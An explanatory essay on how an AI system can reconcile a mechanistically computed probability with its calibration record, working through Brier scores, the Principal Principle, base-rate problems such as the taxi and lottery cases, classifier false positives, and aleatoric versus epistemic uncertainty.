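# When an AI should trust its calibration record over a mechanistic probability

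## Mechanistic probabilities and calibration records

An AI system can arrive at a probability in two ways. It can calculate a mechanistic probability from an account of how outcomes come about, such as the symmetry of a die, a sampling procedure or a causal model. Or it can consult its calibration record, the stored results of its earlier judgments, to see how often judgments of the same kind proved true. People who build and evaluate these systems have to decide when to rely on each, and they can easily choose wrongly because both are written as percentages.

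Take an AI assistant whose user asks for the chance that a five-card hand from a well-shuffled deck contains at least one ace. The assistant counts. There are C(52,5) = 2,598,960 possible hands, where C(n,k) stands for the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these, C(48,5) = 1,712,304 use only the 48 cards that are not aces. If shuffling makes every hand equally likely, the chance of at least one ace is

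1 − C(48,5)/C(52,5) = 0.341.

The assistant's developers also keep logs. On problems of this type, 96% of its answers have been right.

The 0.341 comes from a mechanism, the shuffle and the deal, while the 96% comes from a record of the assistant's past work. Removing one ace from the deck lowers 0.341 to 0.271 but leaves the 96% unchanged. The 96% would rise with a more careful assistant, but aces would turn up no more often. So neither number can replace the other. A player who bets at even money on an ace, as though it were 96% likely, will lose about two bets in three. A developer can't use 0.341 to decide whether a person should check the assistant's card problems, because it would be the right answer even if the assistant usually made mistakes. However, an assistant that errs 4% of the time may have erred here, in which case 0.341 is not the chance of an ace.

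### Chance and credence

An outcome's chance is its objective probability, given the process that produces it. A credence is the degree of belief that a person or system has in a claim. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) that science needs both ideas. A tritium atom's chance of decaying within a year doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and people have credences about that chance.

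Chances in Lewis's sense change with time. He imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every branch. The chance of reaching the center by noon is 42% at the start, 26% by 11:30, after the walker has strayed into a bad region, and 78% by 11:45, after some luck. The walker arrives at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100%. Similarly, before cards are shuffled, the chance that the hand will contain an ace is 0.341. Once the hand lies face down on the table, it either contains an ace or does not, so strictly the chance is 1 or 0. A player who has not looked should still have a credence of 0.341, but the uncertainty is now epistemic (a lack of knowledge) rather than aleatoric (randomness in the process).

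### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if claims made with probability x come true about a fraction x of the time. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), gives the usual illustration: of the events to which the forecaster assigns 30 percent, 30 percent occur in the long run. The calibration curve is the function from stated probability to the observed frequency of being right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush writes it as

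PR(q | P(q) = x) = y,

which reads: the objective probability of a claim q, given that the subject believes q to degree x, is y. For a calibrated subject the curve is the diagonal, y = x. Where it dips below the diagonal the subject is overconfident, and where it rises above, underconfident. Psychologists have measured many such curves in people. On average, Roush reports, high confidence tends to be overconfidence, but the curves differ with the person, the profession and the circumstances.

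For example, a forecaster gives a 0.8 probability of rain on five days and a 0.2 probability on five others. It rains on three of the 0.8 days and on one of the 0.2 days.

| Stated probability | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² = 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80 |

The top row gives one point on the calibration curve, (0.8, 0.6). The point lies below the diagonal, so this forecaster looks overconfident at 0.8. But five days is very little evidence, because even if rain follows 80% of such forecasts in the long run, three or fewer days out of five will be wet about a quarter of the time by chance.

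The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with rain coded as 1 and no rain as 0. Here it is (1.40 + 0.80)/10 = 0.22. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1.

The score goes back to Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where meteorologists had been arguing about how to grade forecasts for half a century. Under many grading schemes a forecaster could do better by hedging than by saying what he thought would happen, and Brier wanted a scheme that removed the temptation. It is easy to check that squared error does so. If a forecaster believes that rain has probability p but states s, the error to expect is

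p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)².

Nothing the forecaster says can alter p(1 − p). The other part is zero only when s = p, so honesty is the best policy. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately. It therefore runs from 0 to 2, and its values are twice the modern ones.)

### Why calibration is not enough

A lazier forecaster says 0.4 on all ten days because it rains there on four days in ten. That figure is the base rate, the frequency of rain in a reference class, which is the set of past cases whose frequency one applies to the present case before looking at anything specific to the day. It rained on four of the ten days, so the lazy forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Their Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the overconfident forecaster's 0.22.

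Brier's own data show a wider gap. He evaluated ten actual forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. On his doubled scale the forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, the stated probabilities tracked the weather but needed adjusting. His highest class of forecast ran from 0.80 to 1.00, but rain followed no more than half the time in any class. His warning, which people still overlook, was that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not establish that the forecasts are useful, because it also matters how often the forecaster moves away from the middle of the scale.

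The meteorologist Allan Murphy made this exact in 1973 by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate them, as Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out, one groups the N forecasts by their stated value. Let P_k be the k-th stated value, n_k the number of times the forecaster used it, o_k the number of those times the event happened, and ō the overall base rate. Then

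reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(o_k/n_k − P_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(o_k/n_k − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō).

Reliability is the average squared distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal, so despite its name, lower is better, and a calibrated forecaster has zero. Resolution measures how far the outcome frequency for each forecast is from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. For the ten forecasts in the table, reliability is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.02, since only the days with a forecast of 0.8 contribute. Resolution is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04, and uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The total score is therefore 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, as before. The forecaster who always says 0.4 has zero reliability and zero resolution, so the score is 0.24.

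Siegert also gives a more intuitive reading based on recalibration, which replaces each stated probability with the frequency that the calibration curve gives for it. The 0.8 forecasts become 0.6, and the score improves from 0.22 to 0.20. That gain of 0.02 is the reliability term. The resolution is the 0.04 difference between the recalibrated score and the base-rate score of 0.24. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, point out that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. A calibration record can therefore correct the probability given to each group of days, but sorting the days into better groups requires other information, which a good account of the mechanism can provide.

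Machine learning researchers usually apply these ideas to the event that the model's answer is correct. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (2026), an explainer from a machine-learning conference, uses the example of an image classifier that is right half the time. If it reports 0.5 confidence on every image, it is calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which images to pass to a person. If it is calibrated and reports 0.6 on half the images and 0.4 on the rest, keeping only the images above 0.5 raises accuracy to 60%. If it reports 0.8 and 0.2 instead, and is still calibrated, accuracy rises to 80%. The explainer also describes an overconfident version that reports 0.9 and 0.7 for those last two groups. It sorts the images just as well, but its reported confidence averages 0.8, so an operator who took it at face value and wanted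 80% accuracy would accept every image and get 50%.

The card assistant's 96% is a flat number, like the 0.5. If the assistant attaches it to every answer, it will be calibrated, but nobody will be able to tell from it which 4% of the answers are wrong. The 0.341 is flat too. An assistant that states it for each of a thousand hands will also be calibrated, also with zero resolution, at a Brier score of about 0.225. But nobody can improve on 0.341 without seeing the cards, whereas a closer look at the problems might well separate the easy counts from those with a trap. The flat 96% has a far better Brier score, about 0.038, but this means little because the whole gap lies in the uncertainty term, which, as Zhu and Ebert stress, has nothing to do with the quality of the forecasts.

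### The Principal Principle

If nobody can improve on 0.341 without seeing the cards, there ought to be a rule that says so. Lewis supplied one and named it the Principal Principle, because he thought it captured everything we know about chance. Let C be any reasonable initial credence function, meaning the degrees of belief a reasonable agent could start from before any evidence comes in. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and let E be any evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at t. Then

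C(A | XE) = x.

If you know the chance of an outcome, your credence in it should equal that chance, unless you have inadmissible evidence, meaning evidence about the outcome that isn't just evidence about its chance.

Lewis motivates the rule with questions about a coin due to be tossed at noon. If you are sure that the chance of heads is 50%, your credence in heads should be 50%. He then adds that the coin has a displaced center of mass, that it has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and that duplicates of it have come up heads about 90% of the time. If you somehow remain sure that the chance this time is 50%, your credence should still be 50%, because this evidence bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance, which you have already settled. In the afternoon, a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin fell heads. Your credence should now be close to 100%, even though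 you are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%. The witness's report is inadmissible at noon because it concerns how the toss turned out.

Known chances have authority because information about the past is, as a rule, admissible. Once someone knows the chance that a coin will land heads, earlier outcomes, the coin's structure and the history of similar coins should not change their confidence in heads. Likewise, if a player really knows that the chance of an ace in a hand is 0.341, their confidence should not change because the last ten hands all held aces, or because of the error rate of whoever did the counting. It should change if they glimpse the ace of spades being dealt into the hand.

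This conclusion depends on the words "really knows". A reader may object that nobody could reasonably stay sure a coin is fair after 86 heads in 100 tosses, which a fair coin would produce less than once in a trillion such runs. Lewis grants that this may be right but says it doesn't affect the principle. A moral code that forbids robbery can also include a rule that those who rob anyway should rob only the rich. Similarly, we can ask what someone who is unreasonably stubborn about chances should believe about outcomes. This is a fair defense of the principle, but it also shows a risk in applying it, because the principle only takes an agent from a chance to a credence and offers no protection if the chance is wrong.

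For an agent who is unsure of the chance, the principle yields an average. In Lewis's last question you give 27% credence to the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% to a chance of 35%, and 51% to a chance of 80%. Your credence in heads should be

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62,

a number that is not the chance on any of the three hypotheses. This is how a calibration record gets a say in a question about cards. The assistant does not simply know that the chance is 0.341. It has a calculation that comes out at 0.341, and calculations like it go wrong 4% of the time. The record is admissible evidence that affects the credence in an ace by affecting how sure the assistant should be of the chance.

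There is also a more direct argument for trusting a record. Roush, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, extends Lewis's principle from chance to any objective probability, including the one in a calibration curve. If you know that claims you believe to degree 0.8 have an objective probability of 0.6, your credence should be 0.6. The argument is strong when the record is all you have. But Alan Hájek's *Interpretations of Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) points out that every rule of this form needs an exception for inadmissible evidence, and that philosophers have oddly discussed the exception only for chance. A known chance can be such evidence when the rule is applied to a record. Someone whose 0.8 claims come true 60% of the time, and who has counted eight red balls among the ten in an urn, has no reason to lower the probability of drawing red to 0.6.

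### What a probability is

The two kinds of number reflect old disagreements about what probability is. On the classical view, which goes back to Laplace, the probability of an event is the number of favorable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases. The ace calculation is an example. This definition seems circular, because "equally possible" seems to mean equally probable. In practice, someone needs grounds for treating the cases as equal, and for cards those grounds are facts about shuffling. The frequency view identifies probability with how often an attribute occurs in a class of cases, which is the natural reading of the 96%. This makes probabilities easy to find, but ties them too closely to the observed counts. A fair coin can land heads nine times in ten, and a coin tossed exactly once would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. One person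 also belongs to many classes, such as males and non-smokers, each with its own frequency of living to 80.

On the subjective view, a probability is a person's degree of confidence, roughly measured by the price at which they would regard a bet as fair. The usual argument for making these degrees obey the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks the laws can end up accepting a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The view applies easily to one-off events like a particular election, but the laws alone are a weak constraint. Hájek notes that a person could be certain of something absurd and still obey them. Something outside the agent must also constrain the degrees, and subjectivists have proposed both known chances and observed frequencies. Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of the view, considered a man who concludes from a toadstool's yellow color that it is unwholesome.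 Ramsey held that the best degree of belief for the man to have is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome.

A designer who wants an AI system to state credences can therefore reasonably justify them by a mechanism or by a calibration record. One argument for the record is that no one can do better than to act on a calibrated prediction as if it were the true probability. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024) points out that such claims assume the person acting has no further information about the case. A doctor who has talked to the patient has further information, and an AI system with a sound model of the process it is forecasting may have some too.

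Suppose the assistant now has a causal model of a pump that gives a probability of 0.9 that the pump will last the year. Of the claims the assistant previously made at 0.9 about similar pumps, 70% came true. Should it report 0.9, 0.7 or something in between? What would its designer need to know about the model and the record to decide?

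## Identify what each number is a probability of

The pump's 0.9 and 0.7 conflict because both are estimates of the probability that this pump will last the year. Many other pairs only appear to conflict. A simple check is to complete the sentence "This is the probability that ..." for each number. The card assistant's 0.341 and 96% need different endings, so nobody has to choose between them. Someone may still have to combine them, and the right way to do that depends on what the record counts.

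| What the record counts | Number from the mechanism | Number from the record | What to do with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 15% of the city's cabs are blue | A witness names a cab's color correctly 80% of the time | Combine them with Bayes's theorem |
| Outcomes of similar forecasts | This pump will last the year, 0.9 | Pumps given 0.9 last the year 70% of the time | Decide whether to adjust the forecast |
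| Correct calculations | A hand contains an ace, 0.341 | The assistant's calculations are right 96% of the time | Allow for the chance that 0.341 is a mistake |

The same percentage can belong in different rows. Suppose the card assistant sees a photograph of a hand and is asked whether it shows an ace. If it answers correctly 96% of the time, whether or not there is an ace, its "yes" is evidence about that hand and raises the asker's probability of an ace from 0.341 to 0.93. If the assistant instead calculated the 0.341, its 96% bears on whether 0.341 was the right starting probability.

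### Bayes's theorem and the taxi problem

The 0.93 comes from Bayes's theorem, which a well-known puzzle illustrates. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. Of the city's cabs, 85% are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. When a court tests the witness under the same conditions, the witness names each color correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue? In *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) report asking many people versions of this question. The most common answer was 80%.

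The correct answer is 41%. In 100 such accidents, 15 would involve blue cabs and 85 green ones. The witness would say "blue" for 12 of the 15 blue cabs and mistakenly for 17 of the 85 green ones. Of these 29 reports of a blue cab, 12 are true, and 12/29 ≈ 0.41.

To put this generally, let H be the hypothesis (the cab was blue) and R the report (the witness says "blue"). P(R | H) means the probability of R given that H is true. Bayes's theorem is

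P(H | R) = P(R | H) P(H) / [P(R | H) P(H) + P(R | not H) P(not H)].

The top line covers true reports, and the bottom line covers all reports of this kind, true and false. It is often quicker to work in odds:

P(H | R) / P(not H | R) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | not H)].

The first bracket holds the odds before the report. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For the cab, the odds after the report are 15/85 × 0.8/0.2 = 12/17, which is a probability of 0.41.

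People who answer 80% have mistaken P(R | H) for P(H | R). This is the base-rate fallacy, in which people judge a hypothesis by the quality of the evidence alone and ignore how common the thing was to begin with. They have the base rate and are willing to use it, because almost everyone answered 15% when Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness. People also gave the base rate some weight when it seemed to have a cause. In another version, the two companies are the same size, but green cabs have 85% of the accidents. The median answer then fell to 60%, presumably because people inferred that the green company's drivers were reckless. Bayes's theorem gives 41% in both versions. A company's share of the cabs may not match its share of hit-and-run accidents, but that is a reason to look for a better base rate rather than ignore base rates.

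Doctors make the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman describe a question that other researchers put to 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and 5% of healthy people test positive for it. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? Almost half said 95%. If the test catches every real case, 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since superseded, performed close to human level on a task of this type.

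The taxi problem also shows how an accurate calibration record can mislead. Suppose the court tested the witness with equal numbers of blue and green cabs. The record would show that 80% of the witness's "blue" answers were correct. On the street, where blue cabs are scarce, only 41% of those answers are correct, even though the witness's eyesight is the same.

### Two lottery reports

A lottery has a million tickets and one winner. A newspaper reports the winning number correctly 99% of the time, and when it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to print any of the other numbers. An online checker tells you whether your ticket won, and it is correct for 99% of winning tickets and 99% of losing ones. How likely is it that you won if the newspaper prints your number, and how likely is it if the checker says you won?

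| | The newspaper prints your number | The checker says "you won" |
|---|---|---|
| You won, and the report is true | 1/1,000,000 × 0.99 = 0.00000099 | 1/1,000,000 × 0.99 = 0.00000099 |
| You lost, and the report is false | 999,999/1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1/999,999 = 0.00000001 | 999,999/1,000,000 × 0.01 = 0.00999999 |
| Probability that you won | 0.99 | 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000 |

The newspaper reader has probably won, but the checker's user has almost certainly lost, because if all million ticket holders use the checker, it will tell about 10,000 losers that they have won.

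The two sources are equally accurate and the prior odds are the same, so the difference comes entirely from how likely each report is if your ticket lost. When the newspaper makes an error, it could print any of 999,999 wrong numbers, and only one of them is yours. When the checker makes an error on a losing ticket, it always shows "you won". The newspaper's likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million, and the checker's is 99.

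In the eighteenth century, David Hume held that testimony becomes less credible as the event it describes becomes more unusual, and that it can't establish a miracle unless its being false would be more miraculous. Richard Price, who had Bayes's essay published posthumously, pointed out that we believe a newspaper's report that ticket 11,423 has won just as readily when the lottery has more tickets (Earman, 1993, *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*). Price was right about newspapers, but Hume's rule works for the checker. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume’s ‘Of Miracles’*, traces Hume's error to overlooking how many different ways a report can be false. Under Millican's repaired rule, a report can't make an unlikely event more probable than not unless a false report of that event, given that it didn't happen, would be less probable than the event itself. The newspaper passes because a false report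 that this ticket won has a probability of 1 in 100 million, while the ticket's chance of winning is 1 in a million. The checker fails, at 1 in 100 against 1 in a million, and so does the taxi witness, at 20% against 15%.

The newspaper's 99% depends on how its mistakes are distributed. Earman suggests that a careless paper is more likely to swap two digits than to print a random number. Suppose the winning number has six different digits and every mistake swaps two neighboring digits, with all five swaps equally likely. The reader whose number is printed should still be 99% confident, because five other numbers could have been misprinted as this one, and a mistake would have turned each of them into it only one time in five. But the remaining 1% is now split among just those five numbers. Someone whose number differs from the printed one by a swap of neighboring digits has a 1 in 500 chance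 of having won and should keep the ticket.

Misprints lower your probability of having won much more if they favor your number. Suppose a friend at the newspaper knows your number and causes half of all its misprints by printing that number as a prank. The newspaper is still right 99% of the time, but the probability that it prints your number when you have lost is now 0.005. Your probability of having won therefore drops from 0.99 to about 1 in 5,000.

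Some reports deserve more trust than others, even when they come from a source whose errors are evenly distributed. Millican imagines a daily draw with four possible outcomes, each 100 times rarer than the one before. Whatever the result, a newspaper reports it correctly 97% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three outcomes.

| Reported outcome | How often the outcome occurs | Probability that the report is true |
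|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 99.99% |
| B | 0.99% | 49% |
| C | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.95% |
| D | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

A reader who gives every report 97% confidence will be calibrated over the long run but badly wrong about C and D. Sorting the record by what the paper reported would only partly help. Thirty years of newspapers would contain about 110 reports of D, almost certainly all false. Those would show that such reports are unreliable, but they are far too few to establish the figure of 1 in 10,000, which requires knowing how the draw works.

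### Classifiers and retrieval

An AI classifier that looks for something rare has the same problem as the lottery checker. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models detect references that other language models invented. In its main test set, 54% of the references were fake. The share would be far lower in an ordinary batch of papers, so the last column of this table applies Bayes's theorem to the same error rates with a 2% base rate.

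| Checker | Fake references it flags | Genuine references it flags | Flags that are right, 54% fake | Flags that are right, 2% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 87% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% |
| Database tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 97% | 35% |

GPT-5.1's flags go from mostly right to wrong 24 times out of 25, although the model is the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro misses half the fakes, but its flags are the most likely to be right of the three models working alone, because it seldom flags a genuine reference. The bottom row is a best case, since Kim and colleagues developed the database tool alongside the test. None of these checkers could justify rejecting a paper automatically. Kim and colleagues conclude that a person must review every flag, and that the false positive rate determines how much work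 that takes.

For a flag to be right at least half the time, its likelihood ratio must be at least as large as the odds against the event. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about tools for predicting violent crime, gives an example with a 1% base rate, where a tool must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a true case as a false one. At a 2% base rate, the ratio must be at least 49, but GPT-5.1's is 2 and the two-stage checker's is 27.

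Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. A lottery checker that told everyone "you lost" would be right 999,999 times in a million. It would be more accurate than the 99% checker but would never find a winner. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes that predictive models can likewise be 99% accurate without detecting a single true case.

Several independent reports can make an unlikely event probable, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Three independent checkers that all report "you won", each with a likelihood ratio of 99, raise the probability of having won to 49%, and a fourth raises it to 99%. Independent reports are hard to get from AI, though, because running one model four times on the same input may repeat the same mistake.

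A retrieval system can resemble either the newspaper or the checker, depending on the question. Suppose a manufacturer has recalled one pump in a million. If you ask an assistant which pump was recalled, and it finds the notice and reads out your serial number, you should probably believe it, since an error would be unlikely to produce your number. If you instead type in your serial number and ask whether the notice covers it, a "yes" is much weaker evidence. Even the open question is reliable only if errors aren't biased toward your number. An assistant that can't find the notice might well repeat a serial number you mentioned earlier in the conversation, which would have the same effect as the prank at the newspaper.

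The share of true cases that a system catches can also vary. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) measured how often language models put the right disease first for patients with rare conditions. The models did best on diseases that affect between 1 and 9 people in 100,000. Their success rate fell almost to zero on the rarest diseases, while the rate for a retrieval system that matched patients' observable traits to diseases barely changed. One average for the model would be too low for the moderately rare diseases and far too high for the rarest. These success rates also don't measure how likely a diagnosis is to be correct once the model has made it. Calculating that also requires knowing how many patients without the disease the model diagnoses with it.

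The base rate itself can come from a faulty instrument. If an online platform uses a language model to find posts that break its rules, the share of posts flagged is not the share that break the rules. Take a rule that 0.1% of posts break, and a model that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 0.19% of posts, and about half the flags will be false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula:

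true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

In the taxi problem, the witness says "blue" for 80% of blue cabs and 20% of the others, which comes to 29% of all cabs. The share of cabs that are blue can be recovered from these rates as (0.29 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 15%. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people how often the witness would say "blue", the usual answer was 15%. People who gave that answer had confused how often the witness says "blue" with how often a cab is blue.

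### Questions to ask before combining two numbers

1. What claim is each number the probability of? Write both out as full sentences. If the sentences are the same, as with the pump, Bayes's theorem for reports is the wrong tool, and the question is whether to adjust one number in light of the other.
2. Which way does the record run? "The checker flags 84% of fakes" and "84% of flagged references are fake" sound alike, and for GPT-5.1 at a 2% base rate the second figure is 4%.
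3. How common was the event in the cases behind the record, and how common is it here? A detection rate and a false positive rate may carry over to a new setting if the cases are otherwise similar. The share of reports that are true will not carry over unless the event is about equally common in both.
4. If the event had not happened, how likely would this exact report be? This requires knowing what else the system could have said, and whether its mistakes favor some answers.
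5. Does one number already include the other?

A developer who can't answer the fourth question doesn't yet have a probability for the event, even if the system's accuracy looks high. In that case, giving the user the base rate and the error rates separately is better than guessing how to combine them.

### Signs of a mix-up

If someone has treated accuracy as the probability of the event, their final answer will equal the accuracy figure, like the 80% for the cab, or 100% minus the false positive rate, like the Harvard doctors' 95%. A good test is to change the base rate and see whether the answer changes. If only one cab in the city were blue, instead of 15% of them, nobody should still be 80% sure that the cab was blue. Isaacs (2021) argues in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism* that a popular thesis linking rational credence to expected reliability rests on the same fallacy.

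The opposite mistake is to reject a good report because the event was improbable. A lottery winner makes this mistake if they see their number in the newspaper but tear up the ticket, reasoning that a misprint is far more likely than a million-to-one win. They should compare the chance of winning with the chance of a misprint that shows their number, rather than the chance of any misprint.

Double counting is harder to spot, because the person doing it is trying to be careful. Suppose the court had tracked the witness's reports in the real city for a year and found that 41% of the "blue" reports were true. That figure already reflects the scarcity of blue cabs. Someone who tries to correct for the base rate by multiplying those odds by 15/85 again will wrongly get 11%. Earman raises a similar worry about Hume, who proposed weighing the testimony against the improbability of the event and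 then subtracting the weaker side from the stronger. There is nothing left to subtract if the first step was a proper Bayesian calculation.

The same mistake is possible with the pump. If the engineers had already lowered the model's estimates to match past failures, and 0.9 is the corrected estimate, then a record of 70% from before the correction is no reason to lower it again. Only the corrected model's forecasts can show whether its 0.9 is still too high.

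## Separate chance from ignorance and test the mechanism

If both numbers are about the same event, as with the pump, the next step is to find out what supports the mechanistic one. A probability of 1/2 can come from long experience of a random process or from knowing almost nothing. New evidence should hardly change it if it rests on experience, but may change it a lot if it rests on ignorance.

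Someone has tossed one coin 10,000 times and got 5,000 heads. Another coin comes from a magician's drawer and could be biased either way by any amount. An assistant should give a probability of 1/2 for heads on the next toss of either coin. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the assistant should still say 0.50 for the tested coin. For the magician's coin, it should say about 0.92, assuming it began by treating every bias as equally likely.

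The uncertainty about the tested coin is almost entirely aleatoric, while a good part of the uncertainty about the magician's coin is epistemic. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, show how to separate the two with a standard result, the law of total variance. Let θ be the coin's chance of heads, and code heads as 1 and tails as 0. Then

Var(toss) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ),

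where E is an average over the values of θ that the forecaster considers possible. E[θ(1 − θ)] is the aleatoric part, the variation that would remain if the forecaster knew θ. Var(θ) is the epistemic part.

| Coin | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested 10,000 times | 0.249975 | 0.000025 | 0.25 |
| Any bias equally likely | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Either two heads or two tails, equally likely | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

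The total is also the expected Brier score of a forecast of 1/2, so you can't tell from one toss which kind of coin the forecaster had. Forecasts about several tosses differ even before the first toss. The probability that the next two tosses are both heads is 1/4 for the tested coin, 1/3 for the magician's coin and 1/2 for the coin with identical sides. The probability that the next ten are all heads is 1/1,024, 1/11 and 1/2, respectively.

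Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) point out in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that the distinction between chance and ignorance matters to engineers because shared ignorance about several parts makes their failures dependent. Suppose a plant has a main pump and a backup, each with a 10% probability of failing this year. If 10% is a known chance and the pumps fail independently, both will fail with probability 1%. But suppose both come from one batch, which is equally likely to be sound, with no failures, or faulty, with each pump independently having a 20% chance of failing. Each pump still has a 10% probability of failing, but the probability of losing both is now 2%. If an assistant reported only the 10%, engineers who assumed independence would calculate half the actual risk of losing both pumps.

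### The weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes used the word "weight" for what the tested coin has and the magician's coin lacks. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight, because the conclusion then rests on more evidence. Keynes thought that weights were hard to measure and that we can only sometimes say which of two is greater. The comparison is easy for repeated tosses of a coin, because we can count them.

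The usual tool is the beta distribution, which describes a forecaster's beliefs about θ with two positive numbers, a and b. The density at each value of θ is proportional to

θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1),

and the probability of heads on the next toss is the mean, a/(a + b). Suppose n more tosses produce k heads. The probability of a particular sequence like that is θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k). Multiplying the density by it, as Bayes's theorem requires, gives another beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. The new probability of heads is therefore

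(a + k)/(a + b + n).

So a and b act like counts of heads and tails already seen, and their sum is the prior's weight in tosses. With a = b = 5,000 for the tested coin, ten heads in a row raise the probability of heads on the next toss from 0.5 to 5,010/10,010 = 0.5005. With a = b = 1, which makes every bias equally likely, they raise it to 11/12 = 0.92.

New evidence can add weight to an estimate and still make it less certain. Suppose an engineer's beliefs about a pump's chance of failing have a = 1 and b = 19, for a mean of 5%. One failure raises the weight from 20 to 21, but it also raises the mean to 9.5% and the standard deviation from 4.8 to 6.3 percentage points.

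An AI system that reports a mechanistic probability should also report its weight, because someone who receives only the probability can't update it. A probability of 1/2 that carries the weight of 10,000 tosses is a different forecast from one that carries the weight of 2.

### Is a coin toss really random?

One can object to calling the tested coin's uncertainty aleatoric, and for coins, dice and pumps the objection is right. A coin in flight obeys Newton's laws, so anyone who knew its exact launch could predict how it would land, and the 1/2 reflects ignorance. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* and conclude that the distinction between chance and ignorance is clear only within a particular model. Haußmann and colleagues agree about dice but note an exception in standard quantum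 mechanics, where no extra detail would predict when a radioactive atom will decay.

Researchers who do use the two terms disagree about what they mean. In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a learner that has narrowed θ down to 0 or 1, as with the coin with identical sides. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses that remain. Researchers also disagree about errors that arise because a model is too simple. Some count them as aleatoric because more data won't remove them, while others count them as epistemic because a better model would. In practice, the two estimates are often hard to distinguish. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests on a wide range of methods in which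 the estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999.

The practical question that remains is what the forecaster could still find out. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly make the term depend on which experiments are available. The kind of data one could collect also matters. More cases of the same kind can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring an additional feature of each case can. Another 10,000 tosses of the tested coin would leave the forecast at about 1/2, but a high-speed camera might improve it a great deal.

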